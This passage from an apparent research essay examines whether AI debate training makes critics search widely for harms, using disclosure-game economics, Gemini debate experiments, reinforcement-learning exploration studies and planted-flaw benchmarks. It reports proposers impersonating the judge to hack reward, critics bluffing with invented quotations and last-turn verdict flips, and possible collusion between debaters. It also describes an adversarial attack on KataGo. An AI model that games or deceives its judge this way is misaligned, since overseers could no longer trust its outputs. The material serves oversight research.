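A debater's reward also depends on the verdict, so the argument carries over to debate reasonably well. However, each advocate in the model knows what to look for and how likely the search is to succeed. The model also assumes that the ministry commits to its payments in advance. Debate's designers can do the same, because they fix the scoring rule before training. *Investment in concealable information by biased experts* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2017) drops this assumption and considers experts who can hide what they find. One expert's search can then weaken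 another's incentive to search. *Partisan Advocates* extends the model of Dewatripont and Tirole to contracts that also pay for information, and finds that partisan agents cost less to hire than impartial ones.

Evidence may also be harder for one side to gather than for the other. *Information Gatekeepers*, by Brocas, Carrillo and Palfrey, analyses two adversaries who pay to gather public evidence. When evidence becomes more expensive for one of them, that side gathers less and the other gathers more. Laboratory participants behaved much as the theory predicted, making mistakes about 15% of the time. In the hospital debate, the proposer can estimate waiting times from existing records, while the critic would have to work out who will be operating in ten years. If the result carries over, the judge will hear a lot about waiting times and little about successors.

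### Audiences that have never considered the question

Heifetz, Meier and Schipper (2021), in *Prudent Rationalizability in Generalized Extensive-form Games with Unawareness*, change one assumption in the seller's problem. The buyer knows that the product may be of low or high quality but has never thought of a second feature. That feature makes a high-quality product better and a low-quality product worse. With full knowledge, the buyer might order the following amounts:

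| Product | Units ordered |
|---|---|
| Low quality, with the feature | 2 |
| Low quality, without it | 4 |
| High quality, without it | 6 |
| High quality, with it | 8 |

A buyer who is unaware of the feature values every product as if it lacked the feature. A seller whose high-quality product has the feature will mention it and sell eight units instead of six. A seller whose low-quality product has the feature will keep quiet and sell four units instead of two.

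Scepticism no longer protects a buyer who has never thought of the feature. That buyer assumes the worst only about quality, whereas one who knew the feature might be present could demand proof about it and assume the worst if the seller gave none. Likewise, a judge may demand proof about waiting times, budgets and bookings but infer nothing from the proposer's silence about training.

Li and Schipper, in *Disclosure under Unawareness*, tried a similar game with people. Information unravelled when buyers knew about both dimensions, but not when they were unaware of the second. This matched the theory, but the cause was different. Some sellers naively mentioned the second dimension, and buyers became confused. A critic's unfamiliar objection could cause the same confusion even if it is sound.

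Whether a proposer volunteers a harm may also depend on how many judges already suspect it. In *Information Disclosure and Consumer Awareness*, Li, Peitz and Zhao consider a monopolist whose product has a drawback that only some customers know to ask about. They find that the firm becomes less likely to disclose the drawback as the share of unaware customers grows. The firm discloses more if it can target its disclosures more precisely, because it can then inform the customers who are already aware without alerting the others.

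Competition can solve this problem. Schipper and Woo (2019), in *Political Awareness, Microtargeting of Voters, and Negative Electoral Campaigning*, model an election in which voters overlook some political issues and do not know exactly where the candidates stand. If candidates can send different messages to different voters, the election ends as it would if voters knew about every issue and every candidate's position. Schipper and Woo find that competition is needed to make voters aware of the issues they overlook, but not to remove their uncertainty about the candidates' positions. A lone candidate would have to answer the questions voters already have, but could avoid raising issues they had overlooked.

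The result can fail if candidates cannot target their messages or if voters reason poorly about why a candidate raised an issue. Negative campaigning then restores it, at least in elections where the majority winner takes office. This is encouraging for debate, because a critic's whole role is to argue against the other side. But an election only has to pick the better candidate, and the campaigners already know the issues that voters have missed. If neither debater has thought of the missing successors, someone has to look for them first.

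### Harms that both answers share

Both debaters may know of a harm and still have no reason to mention it. In *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness*, Francetich and Schipper (2025) study a buyer who has not considered all the costs a supplier might have. Some suppliers gain by telling the buyer about a possible cost it has not considered, but no supplier mentions one that makes all suppliers look worse.

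The same thing can happen when debaters defend rival answers. Suppose the judge scores each hospital schedule by its benefits minus the harms that the judge knows about, and gives the present schedule a score of 0. Schedule A's shorter waits are worth 6 and schedule B's are worth 5. Both give the hard operations to senior surgeons, and the later shortage would cost 8. The effect of raising this harm depends on what the judge is comparing:

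| Comparison | Before anyone raises the harm | Afterwards | Who gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| A with B, harm of 8 in each | A leads by 1 | A leads by 1 | Nobody |
| A with B, harm of 8 in A and 6 in B | A leads by 1 | B leads by 1 | B's debater |
| A with the present schedule | A leads by 6 | The present schedule leads by 2 | The present schedule's debater |
| A with a pass mark of 0 | A passes by 6 | A fails by 2 | A lone critic |

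In the first row, the harm lowers both scores by 8, so the gap stays the same. A debater who mentions it uses up words and gains no votes. The hospital adopts A, which leaves it 2 points worse off than if it had done nothing. The judge would benefit greatly from hearing about the shortage, but a zero-sum game rewards information only when it moves votes from one side to the other.

The second row is only slightly better for the hospital. The judge learns about the harm because B's debater gains by pointing out that it is smaller in B. But if the judge must still choose one of the two schedules, B wins with a true score of −1. A debater's incentive to raise a harm depends on how much it differs between the schedules, so debaters might argue over a small difference in cost and never mention a disaster common to both.

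Adding a "do nothing" answer gives one debater a reason to raise the full harm. The original rules from Irving and colleagues allow this, since the debaters choose their own answers. A second debater who knew about the shortage could defend the present schedule instead of B. But the option helps only if the question permits that answer, the debater thinks of the harm before committing to another answer, and doing nothing avoids the harm. If senior surgeons already perform nearly all the hard operations, the present schedule has the same problem, so the harm again gives neither debater an advantage.

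A lone critic doesn't face this difficulty as long as the judge applies a fixed standard. The difficulty may return if the judge instead grades A against other recent proposals. If all of those proposals neglect training too, A will look no worse than usual even after the critic points out the neglect.

### A stock objection compared with a search

Even a lone critic may do better with something easier. Suppose it has a stock objection, such as a complaint that the overtime estimate is too low, that wins 30% of its debates. It could instead search for delayed harms. The search finds one in 5% of cases, and the judge accepts the forecast in half of those. The search therefore wins

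*0.05 × 0.50 = 0.025,*

or 2.5% of debates. The stock objection wins twelve times as often. A judge who accepted every forecast would only raise the figure for the search to 5%. With a judge who accepts half of them, the critic would have to find a harm in more than 60% of cases before searching became the better choice.

A sensible critic could search first and fall back on the stock objection if it found nothing. It would then win

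*0.05 × 0.50 + 0.95 × 0.30 = 0.31,*

or 31% of debates. If it raised both objections whenever it found a harm, and each had an independent chance of persuading the judge, it would win almost 32%. A free search is therefore worth having, but the gain is only one or two percentage points, which a small cost can wipe out. If the effort spent on searching reduced the stock objection's success rate from 30% to 28%, the critic would do better not to search.

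Such a small advantage might also be hard to learn in training. With win rates near 30%, an experimenter would need roughly 17,000 debates under each strategy for a one-percentage-point difference to reach two standard errors. A training algorithm learns from the same noisy results, although it does not run that comparison.

These figures are invented, and competition could change them. If the proposer learned to estimate overtime accurately, the stock objection might win only 2% of debates, and searching for delayed harms would then be slightly better. Self-play should create this kind of pressure. But the search also has to work better than every other easy objection, including quibbles and false alarms, and the critic can switch to one of those when the stock objection stops working.

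### Debaters who are behind

A critic that expects to lose has more reason to take a chance. Irving and colleagues compare it to a Go player who is behind and starts a large fight. The fight lowers the player's expected final score but raises the chance of winning, and the size of a defeat doesn't matter.

Suppose a critic needs a score above 0 to win. Its usual argument has an expected score of −3 with a standard deviation of 1, while a more speculative one has an expected score of −4 with a standard deviation of 3. If the scores follow a bell curve, the critic wins about 0.1% of the time with the usual argument and about 9% with the speculative one. A critic that expects to lose should therefore choose the speculative argument, even though it scores worse on average. Searching for a subtle delayed harm could produce such an argument.

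The scoring rule affects how strong this incentive is. Suppose a stock objection always wins two of eight votes, while a search for a hidden harm wins all eight votes in 2.5% of debates and none in the rest. If the critic's reward is its share of the votes, as in the training by Kenton and colleagues, the stock objection averages 0.25 and the search averages 0.025. If the reward is instead 1 for a majority and 0 otherwise, the stock objection gets nothing and the search still averages 0.025.

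Winner-takes-all scoring would therefore encourage bluffing as well as long-shot searches. If an invented forecast of a staff shortage persuaded the judge in 4% of debates, it would win more often than an honest search that succeeded in 2.5%, and it would take less work. Irving and colleagues suggest that judges could discourage reckless play by giving one side a score between −1 and 1 and the other side its negative. Debaters would then lose reward on average by making moves that increased the chance of an upset but worsened their expected score. But this scoring would also remove much of a losing critic's reason to look for subtle harms. To choose between the two scoring rules, designers would have to know whether losing critics mostly find real harms or mostly invent them.

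### Learning from the judge's verdicts

A critic in training also has to discover which arguments win. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) analyses this problem mathematically. In each round, the proposer answers a yes-or-no question, the debaters exchange arguments and the judge gives a verdict. The debaters know the set of possible judges but not which one they face, and they never see the true answer. Lechner and colleagues count how many wrong answers the proposer gives over T rounds.

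A critic that tries only to minimise its worst-case losses has no reason to prefer any strategy, because the proposer might always have an unanswerable argument. In the paper's example, the same question comes up every round, and the proposer has two arguments. The first settles the question correctly, while the second leaves the verdict to the critic's reply. With probability 1/4, the proposer starts with the wrong answer and the second argument. If the critic replies in the proposer's favour, the wrong answer wins and the proposer repeats it forever, so the expected number of wrong answers over T rounds is at least T/4.

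Lechner and colleagues propose judging the critic by its regret, which counts only the losses it could have avoided. In this example, a critic that minimises regret always argues against the proposer's answer, and the expected number of wrong answers falls to at most 1.5, however many rounds there are. The permanent error arose because the critic never tried a refutation that was available in every round.

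Even critics and proposers that minimise regret can do worse than a cooperating pair. In another example, the judge reveals the answer to one special question whatever the debaters say. The answer to every other question is known to be no, but the proposer has to guess which argument will stand up to the critic, and in the worst case it fails half the time. A proposer that also guesses at random on the special question, ignoring what the judge has already revealed, still has the best possible worst-case regret. If the special question comes up in every round, this proposer is wrong half the time on average, while a cooperating pair guesses once, learns the answer from the judge and is right in every later round.

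This example shows that the worst-case standard allows competing debaters to learn badly, but not how often they will. A competitive proposer that remembered the verdict would meet the same standard and would also be wrong at most once. The cooperating pair also has the advantage of aiming to give correct answers, a goal that trainers cannot easily provide. When nobody can check the answers, trainers can reward a pair only for seeming correct. Irving and colleagues warned that two debaters with a shared reward for honesty could collude on statements that sounded consistent but were false.

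The results about unreliable judges concern cooperating debaters, and they are discouraging. Suppose there are 40 possible arguments that the answer to a question is yes, and either exactly one of them proves it or the answer is no. The debaters can try two arguments per round, so with a reliable judge they can test all 40 in 20 rounds and give at most 10 wrong answers. If the judge wrongly dismisses the decisive argument the first five times it appears, the debaters can't tell it from the useless ones until they try it a sixth time, and their expected number of wrong answers is at least about 50. In general, k misjudged rounds can multiply the number of mistakes by an amount proportional to k. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the correct answer after each guess, the error rate instead approaches the share of rounds with faulty feedback.

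Noise can even remove all the information in the verdicts. In another example, random arguments produce the correct verdict three quarters of the time, and cooperating debaters with a reliable judge give fewer than nine wrong answers on average, no matter how long they continue. If the judge is wrong in a random third of the rounds, whatever the arguments, random arguments produce the correct verdict only 2/3 × 3/4 = 1/2 of the time. The debaters then learn nothing and stay wrong half the time. A judge who often dismisses sound forecasts of delayed harm could plausibly have a similar effect on a critic that has begun to make them.

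Lechner and colleagues built these examples by hand to show what can happen in the worst case. They did not train language models, and their setting has only yes-or-no answers and a finite set of arguments. The debaters have every argument available from the start, so they may fail to learn which one matters, but they never have to think of a new one.

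## Training experiments: what critics learn and what they never try

A language model in debate training has no list of arguments to choose from, so what it learns depends on what it happens to write. Several groups have trained debaters and examined what their critics learned. Nearly all used questions with known answers so that they could measure whether debate was working. As a result, their critics looked for mistakes in a finished answer, which is a narrower task than the hospital critic's search for harms that a plan might cause.

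### Google DeepMind's mathematics experiment

The most thorough test so far is Kenton and colleagues' August 2026 study. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics problems, with a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, as the judge. The judge, which stayed the same throughout, could solve about 67% of the problems set aside for testing on its own. The model in training began slightly below that level and soon passed it, which let the experimenters study what they wanted to, a supervisor weaker than the system it supervises.

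The experiments compared training with and without a critic. They also included a model trained on the known answers, to show how well a model could do with a perfect source of reward.

| What the reward depended on | Peak accuracy on test problems |
|---|---|
| The judge, reading the solution alone | 72.6% |
| The judge, reading the solution and a critique | 74.7% |
| The known answers | 77.3% |

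The critic added 2.1 of a possible 4.7 percentage points, or about 45%. This estimate is based on three training runs without a critic, four with one, and one with the known answers. Kenton and colleagues estimate a 99.87% probability that debate has the higher peak, but warn that this figure is overconfident because it treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

A larger difference appeared after the peak. Without a critic, the proposer's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. The proposer had learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or an opponent. About 90% of its solutions contained such comments by 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by 60%. Meanwhile, the judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. With a critic, accuracy stayed near its peak. That would be valuable in a case like the hospital's, where nobody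 could measure accuracy to know when to stop training.

So an opponent can make it much harder for a proposer to fool a judge. The experiment is weaker evidence about how widely an opponent searches. A critic checking a wrong solution can find the faulty step in the text, or work out the answer itself and notice that the two differ. But the hospital schedule doesn't mention the missing successors, so a critic can't find them just by reading it.

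The DeepMind team explain in their commentary on the experiment that they intend to keep only the proposer's first answer when they deploy the model. The critic exists to improve the training signal, and it may even lie, as long as the proposer ends up giving good answers. Under this plan, no critic will examine the schedule the hospital asks for, so the proposer will avoid schedules that leave no successors only if critics raised that kind of harm often enough during training.

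### What the critic learned

The critic came to rely on pointing out skipped steps and quibbling over wording. To find out when learning stopped, Kenton and colleagues matched critics against proposers from slightly earlier and later in training. The critic improved for roughly the first quarter of the run and the proposer for roughly the first 40%, after which neither made consistent progress. The critic's win rates would look the same whether it had found the best objections available or had stopped producing new ones.

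The critic did better in a further test, in which the experimenters froze the proposer and trained only the critic, this time using the known answers. It learned to classify solutions as right or wrong reasonably well when rewarded for doing so, but improved only slowly when rewarded for convincing the judge of the correct verdict. The experimenters suspect that the judge's votes were too noisy to learn from, or that the judge was too resistant to changing its verdict. In either case, the critic could recognise errors that it could not get the judge to accept. Convincing a judge is probably harder with a forecast about hospital staffing in ten years than in mathematics, where the critic can show its working.

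Kenton and colleagues also weakened the judge by switching off its step-by-step reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than fifty words. The critic then relied mainly on bluffing. It invented quotations from the proposer's solution, falsely accused the proposer of misreading the question, and used bold type and capitals for emphasis. Its valid objections were almost always about copying mistakes. Allowing the proposer to reply raised accuracy nearly to the level reached with the normal judge and no reply.

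Like this weakened judge, a judge who hears a ten-year forecast cannot check the claim for itself. A reply from the proposer would help less with a forecast, because the proposer can expose an invented quotation by pointing to what it actually wrote but cannot refute an invented shortage that way.

Accuracy collapsed in early runs without word limits, but the DeepMind team acknowledge that the limits may also keep out substantive criticism. A critic could state the objection about successors in well under 100 words, but might not have room for the evidence needed to convince a sceptical judge, such as the surgeons' ages, the number of operations a trainee needs and the difficulty of recruiting from elsewhere.

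The most worrying result for breadth comes from an experiment on the amount of training data. Models trained on only a fifth of the problems learned to fool the judge sooner. The ability to win the judge's approval also carried over to new problems better than mathematical skill did. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a judge's weaknesses are much the same from one problem to the next, whereas mathematical skills are more specific. If so, a critic should learn general-purpose complaints faster than particular ones. It can practise accusing a hospital plan of underestimating costs in almost every debate, but it can use the objection about successors only when a plan deprives junior surgeons of practice.

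### Whether competition improves the critic

Kenton and colleagues contrast their results with a concurrent experiment on easier mathematics problems. The model had largely mastered these problems before training, so the experimenters made the task harder by limiting its reasoning to 768 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). The proposer became more accurate, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections, and the judge increasingly rejected correct solutions. In a version where the critic spoke twice, it learned to call a solution correct at first and then call it wrong in its last turn, when the proposer could no longer reply. Rising proposer accuracy is therefore not evidence that the critic is searching well.

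In 2026, the research group Arcadia Alignment asked whether making the critic more competitive helps at all. For each of 28 questions in programming, formal proof and grid puzzles, the group generated 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each solution, and a weaker model scored every pair. The group then selected the solutions and critiques that did best, which imitated the effect of training without training any models. This method, called best-of-n sampling, takes much less compute than training and lets researchers strengthen one side while leaving the other unchanged.

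Adding a critic generally improved the accuracy of the winning solutions. Using the most damaging of ten critiques instead of an ordinary one made no measurable difference. The team caution that they could have missed a small benefit, because estimates are noisier when they depend on a few extreme samples.

This seems to conflict with some preliminary runs by Kenton and colleagues, in which using a critic that did not learn alongside the proposer was no better than using none. The two findings may be compatible, because choosing the best of ten applies much less pressure than a full training run, and nothing learned on one question carries over to the next. A fixed critic may be good enough until the proposer learns to get past it. The evidence doesn't yet settle whether competition makes critics search better.

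Individual questions in the Arcadia study show more clearly what selection can do. In one, a program used the formula N·M·(N·M + N − 1) for the average number of steps a random walker needs to visit every point of a star-shaped network with N arms of length M. One critique tested the formula on two arms of length one, counted six steps as the formula predicts, and found no fault there. Another critique tested the same case, counted four steps and said the formula was wrong. The judge gave the program a 59% chance of being correct after the first critique and 0% after the second.

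The true average is five steps. The walker takes one step to reach the first end, then needs an average of two round trips through the centre, at two steps each, to reach the other. The formula does fail, so the second critique led the judge to the right verdict. But the critique's arithmetic was wrong too, so selection rewarded a critic that had chosen a good test and miscalculated the result.

On another programming question, even the strongest critique contained no working counterexample, and favouring the most persuasive critiques reduced accuracy. Selecting among sampled critiques can only favour an objection that at least one of them raises.

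*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) describes the first clear success in training language models to debate. The experiment covered only debates about short stories that the judge could not read, with each debater defending an assigned answer. Training on self-play debates raised the judge's accuracy by 4 percentage points, and the debaters learned to quote nearly twice as many words from the stories.

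Refutation added little to the judge's accuracy, which was 77% after a debate and 75% after speeches by two models that had never seen each other's arguments. The debaters appear to have helped mainly by showing the judge more of the story. The stories contained everything the debaters needed, but the hospital's critic would have to connect facts that don't appear together in any document.

### Why an objection that nobody makes earns nothing

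Many reinforcement learning methods for language models work by comparing several attempts at the same task. In one common version, the size and direction of the adjustment for each attempt depend on its advantage:

*advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards*

Training makes an attempt more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) points out that when every attempt at a task fails, all the rewards are 0, so their average is 0 and so is every advantage. The model then learns nothing from the task, even though it most needs a new approach on tasks of this kind.

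Suppose a critic writes eight critiques of the hospital schedule. Seven are about overtime, and the judge rejects them, for a reward of 0. The eighth is about who will perform the hard operations in ten years, and the judge accepts it, for a reward of 1. The average reward is 1/8 and the standard deviation is about 0.33, so the eighth critique has an advantage of about +2.6 and each of the others has about −0.4. Training will then make the critic noticeably more likely to raise that question. If none of the eight critiques had raised it, training could not have strengthened it, even if the judge would have accepted it every time.

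If the critic complains about overtime in all eight critiques and wins each time, the rewards are equal and every advantage is again 0. Training therefore doesn't teach a critic to look for harder objections if it always wins with an easy one.

How often a critic will stumble on an objection depends on how likely it is to begin with. Suppose a critic has a one-in-a-million chance of raising the successors in any turn, and that it takes 100,000 turns during training. The probability that it raises them at least once is

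*1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^100,000 ≈ 9.5%.*

If the chance were one in ten thousand, it would raise them about ten times on average, and the probability of never raising them would be about 1 in 22,000.

The objection must then persuade the judge. If the judge accepts it half the time, the probability of at least one rewarded attempt falls from 9.5% to 4.9% in the one-in-a-million case. In the one-in-ten-thousand case, the critic would get about five rewarded attempts on average. These might be enough to establish the behavior, but they would compete with a stock objection that wins 30% of the time and could succeed tens of thousands of times over the same period.

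These calculations assume that the critic's chance of raising the objection stays fixed, but in practice training would change it. The objection would become more likely if training rewarded questions about who will carry out a plan. It would probably become less likely if training rewarded complaints about overtime, because those complaints would take up more and more of the critic's turns. So it matters a great deal whether reinforcement learning tends to widen or narrow the range of things a model does.

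### Whether reinforcement learning adds new abilities

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and visual puzzles. They counted a problem as solved if at least one of k attempts was correct (pass@k). The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models overtook them when each had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics test, an original model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts.

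Yue and colleagues concluded that training made the models better at choosing among solutions they could already produce but eliminated some rare ones. If the same happens to critics, a model that might raise the missing successors once in 200 critiques before training might never raise them afterward.

The ProRL team, which trained models for much longer than usual, disagreed. It argued that prolonged training lets a model solve some problems that the original model fails even after extensive sampling (cited in Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026, *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*).

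Newer evidence on released models mostly favours Yue and colleagues. *What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) compared 20 models, including ProRL's second version, with the models they started from. Yang divided each improvement into three parts: finishing within the length limit, answering correctly more often, and solving problems that the starting model got wrong in all eight of its attempts. The third part never added more than 2.1 percentage points on any of four sets of physics and mathematics problems. Only the trained models solved 144 of the physics problems, and just 3.5% of those successes held up when Yang repeated the attempts or read the solutions. The ProRL model's whole gain on physics, at the length limit used in its training, came from finishing within that limit. The small number of new solutions is more striking because eight failures are a lenient standard for saying that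 a model cannot solve a problem.

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, found that the benefit of training can depend on few token choices. They let an untrained model write solutions and replaced its token only where the trained model preferred a different one. Replacing about 4% of tokens recovered 90.5% of the improvement. Forcing the untrained model to begin with "Alright", the trained model's usual opening, recovered 35% by itself. Training also made the model more uniform. Its 16 attempts at a problem had 3.2 different openings on average, down from 15.6.

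Abdulsalam and colleagues provide the strongest evidence that training can create new strategies. They trained a small model to rewrite strings of symbols in an invented language, so that they could check every step. They then gave it problems that were too long to solve one basic step at a time within the length limit. Before reinforcement learning, the model solved 17.5% of the test problems within 1,024 attempts and none at the two hardest levels. Afterward, it reliably solved even the hardest ones within 16 attempts. It first got better at the basic steps and then learned to combine several of them into one. A 4-billion-parameter language model showed a similar effect when it learned to simplify logic circuits.

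The hospital critic needs to do something similar by combining two facts it already has, that surgeons learn by operating and that they retire. But the model in the experiment had practised each basic step many times, and a correct combination always earned a reward. The critic gets no reward for considering retirement until it turns the thought into an objection that the judge accepts.

Some other results are also encouraging. *KARL* (2026) reports that training search agents with reinforcement learning improved their best score among k attempts for every value of k, and let them solve questions they had failed before training. A critic's task may be closer to searching for evidence than to solving a set mathematics problem. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) reports that training made models much better at recalling facts they had rarely produced before, although it did not add new facts. That could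 help with findable harms, since the necessary facts are by definition available.

The starting point also seems to matter. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), applying reinforcement learning directly to an early version of a model widened the range of problems it could solve. When researchers first trained the same version on worked examples, reinforcement learning only made it more consistent. *What pass@k Cannot Measure* (2026) notes that researchers disagree about which training methods narrow a model's range, and whether any do. It also warns that a better pass@k score alone cannot show that a model has kept its original range.

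Reinforcement learning can probably extend a model's range when the model already knows the pieces and each extension is rewarded soon after the model first tries it. Delayed harms often meet the first condition, but whether they meet the second depends on the judge.

A researcher could test this directly for critics by taking plans with known harms, generating several hundred critiques of each plan before and after debate training, and counting the different valid harms they raise. If the trained critic wins more debates but raises fewer kinds of harm, debate training is narrowing the critic's search for harms.

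### A weakness that self-play did not reveal

A mistake can survive an enormous amount of self-play. KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs, learned by playing against itself and plays far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) froze a copy of KataGo and trained another program solely to beat it. The new program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings. It won by luring KataGo into forming a ring of connected stones and then surrounding the ring, not by playing Go well. KataGo treated the ring as safe until it was too late to save it.

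The attack that beat KataGo also beat other superhuman Go programs without further training, and human experts learned to use it without help from a computer.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng et al., 2024) then tested three defences: training KataGo on specially constructed positions, putting it through repeated rounds of attack and defence, and changing the design of its neural network. Some of these defences stopped known attacks, but none stopped a newly trained attacker. Most of the successful new attacks were variations on the ring.

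Self-play had left the weakness in place because a mistake doesn't hurt a player unless the opponent exploits it. If both players believe that a ring of stones is safe, neither has a reason to attack one, and millions of games between them will contain very little evidence that the belief is wrong. The same is true of two copies of a debater if neither considers who will replace the senior surgeons. The proposer keeps winning with schedules that have this flaw, and neither side sees any sign in the results that something is missing.

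The comparison with Go has limits. Language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, including a great deal about training and retirement, so two copies are less likely to be completely blind to a common kind of harm than two programs that learned Go from each other. But the Go attacker had an advantage that no critic of a ten-year plan will have. The rules of Go decided every game within minutes, so the attacker could be sure that a successful trick had worked. A critic trained in the same way against a frozen proposer would learn from the judge's votes, so it could just as easily discover the judge's blind spots as the proposer's.

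### Ways to widen the search

One remedy is to train the proposer against a pool of opponents instead of its latest copy. A pool that includes earlier critics can stop the proposer from returning to a flaw that the current critic no longer looks for. But if all the critics descend from the same model and none has ever raised a particular harm, the pool will not expose it either.

Differences between the critics matter much more than their number. Ten copies that each have a one-in-a-million chance of mentioning the successors have a combined chance of about one in 100,000. A single critic with a different background and a one-in-a-thousand chance is about a hundred times more likely to mention them than all ten copies together. Finding out how often different models overlook the same things would require comparing them directly.

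Giving the critic and the proposer separate copies of the model is a smaller step. Kenton and colleagues note that their two roles may have interfered with each other because they shared one model, and that separating them would double the memory required. But both copies would still start with the same knowledge. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained separate copies of a one-billion-parameter model in a prover-estimator debate. The debaters settled into strategies that exploited the estimator's weaknesses or conveyed no useful information.

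*Agon*, a 2026 method, goes further by training two models that are about equally strong but behave differently. On difficult mathematics problems, it doubled the single-attempt accuracy of the standard method. This makes dissimilar opponents look promising, but accuracy in mathematics doesn't measure how many kinds of harm a critic can think of.

Designers could also reward variety, for example by giving a critic a bonus for an objection that no other critique in its group has raised. The critic might then just produce a greater variety of quibbles, so the bonus would work only if the judge could tell a new kind of harm from a reworded complaint about overtime. *RLAC* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains models with an adversarial critic on open-ended tasks, where the criteria for a good answer are too numerous and too often unstated to check one by one. These tasks are much closer to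 the hospital's problem than mathematics is, but somebody still has to decide whether the criterion the critic names is a real one.

*What pass@k Cannot Measure* reports that making the trained model's choices more random narrows the gap in coverage between the trained and original models but does not close it. Zhang and colleagues got better results with the method they used for their diagnosis, which takes only a few choices from the trained model and the rest from the original. It solved 67.5% of problems within 256 attempts, compared with 61.4% for the trained model alone. A debate could use an untrained model in a similar way, by having it suggest objections and letting the trained critic argue for the best of them.

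Trainers can also generate more critiques for each plan. *BroRL* (2025) recommends using many more attempts per question than usual, partly because this makes learning more stable. If an objection has a one-in-ten-thousand chance of appearing in each critique, a group of eight will include it 0.08% of the time and a group of 512 about 5% of the time. Larger groups therefore help with uncommon objections, but they take much more compute and do little for a one-in-a-million objection.

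How the judge combines the critiques then matters. A follow-up to the Arcadia study found that averaging the judge's scores over many ordinary critiques usually helped more than giving extra weight to the harshest ones. But averaging would give a rare objection little effect. Suppose one critique in 50 mentions the successors and lowers the judge's score for the schedule from 0.8 to 0.2, while the others leave it at 0.8. The average falls by only about 0.01.

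Showing the critic good examples may be the most effective of these remedies. Cai and colleagues identified problems that a model rarely or never solved in 256 attempts. In each of three rounds, a stronger model wrote worked solutions to 20 of these problems, and the weaker model was trained on them before reinforcement learning continued. On average, this raised the share of test problems that the models could solve within 256 attempts by 9.8 percentage points, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points.

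In debate, people could supply a few critiques about skills that disappear, maintenance that nobody schedules or burdens that fall on a later generation. The critic might then raise objections it would almost never have written before, often enough for training to reinforce them. However, people have to think of the kind of harm in advance. The critic might generalize to related harms, but there is no assurance that it will find kinds that those people also overlooked.

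To check whether these measures had worked, designers would still need the exploration guarantees that Buhl and colleagues call for, which must cover deliberate gaps as well as accidental ones. Besides training a model to predict the value of further exploration, Buhl and colleagues suggest sampling a trusted model many times to see whether it finds better strategies, or training one debater further while the other stays fixed. They also suggest examining a model's internal workings for signs that its training stopped too early, or using test models to study how such failures arise. They expect that new ways of examining models internally will be necessary.

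Sampling a trusted model can prove that a critic is missing something, but it cannot easily prove that the critic is missing nothing. In the Arcadia study, even the strongest critique of one faulty program contained no working counterexample. An examiner relying on those samples would have concluded that the critic had nothing more to find.

Further training against a fixed opponent has a better record, and is essentially how Wang and colleagues exposed KataGo. But a failed attack is much less informative than a successful one, because some defended versions of KataGo withstood every known attack and then lost to a new attacker.

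All these approaches also measure exploration by the reward a model could still gain, and in debate the judge gives that reward. If the judge dismisses every ten-year forecast, a critic that never makes one loses no reward, so it could pass all of these tests without ever raising the question of who will replace the surgeons.

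## Tests in which the experimenter knows what is missing

An experimenter who plants a flaw can count how often critics miss it without relying on a judge's opinion of their objections. Researchers have planted flaws in research designs, scientific papers and computer code, and have written everyday questions that conceal a well-known danger. Unlike win rates, these tests can show whether a model failed to notice a problem or noticed it and carried on anyway.

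### Flaws planted in research designs

*Tampered ML* (Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues, 2026) started with experiments from 981 papers presented at major machine-learning conferences. For each experiment, a language model described the design, devised a flaw and edited the description to include it. The typical description was about 1,050 words long, and the typical edit changed 2% of the text. In about a fifth of the 1,858 pairs of original and edited descriptions, the edit made a second factor vary along with the one under study, so the result could no longer show which one mattered.

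The models had to pick the sounder design from each pair of versions. They saw each pair twice, in opposite orders, and earned credit only if they chose the original both times, which would happen 25% of the time by guessing. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 earned credit on 77.9% of the pairs, Claude Fable 5 on 79.6% of those it agreed to answer, and an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, on 43%.

The models are probably somewhat better at this task than the scores suggest. Ebadian and colleagues removed pairs that a panel of models could already solve, so the remaining flaws are harder than average. Some pairs are also defective. Human specialists checked a sample, and the team then estimated that 86% of the pairs contain a real flaw that matters. The specialists confirmed only 66% of the checked pairs that three leading models all failed. Their usual reason for rejecting a pair was that the edited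 design seemed to them a legitimate alternative.

Opus 4.6 did badly mainly because its choice often changed when the order of the pair was reversed. It chose the original in exactly one of the two orders for another 871 pairs, or 47%, so it was right at least once for about 90% of pairs. To find out whether these inconsistent successes were luck, the researchers had another model compare the reasons for each correct choice with a description of the planted flaw. An "exact" match had to identify the altered detail and explain correctly why it was harmful. The other labels covered reasons that identified the same detail but explained it differently, named a different but valid flaw, or named no flaw at all.

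| Model | Pairs right in one order only | Exact | Same detail, different explanation | No flaw named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 435 | 92.6% | 7.4% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 871 | 92.0% | 8.0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 261 | 90.4% | 9.6% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 258 | 86.4% | 13.6% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 438 | 83.6% | 15.5% | 0.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 563 | 75.7% | 24.3% | 0% |
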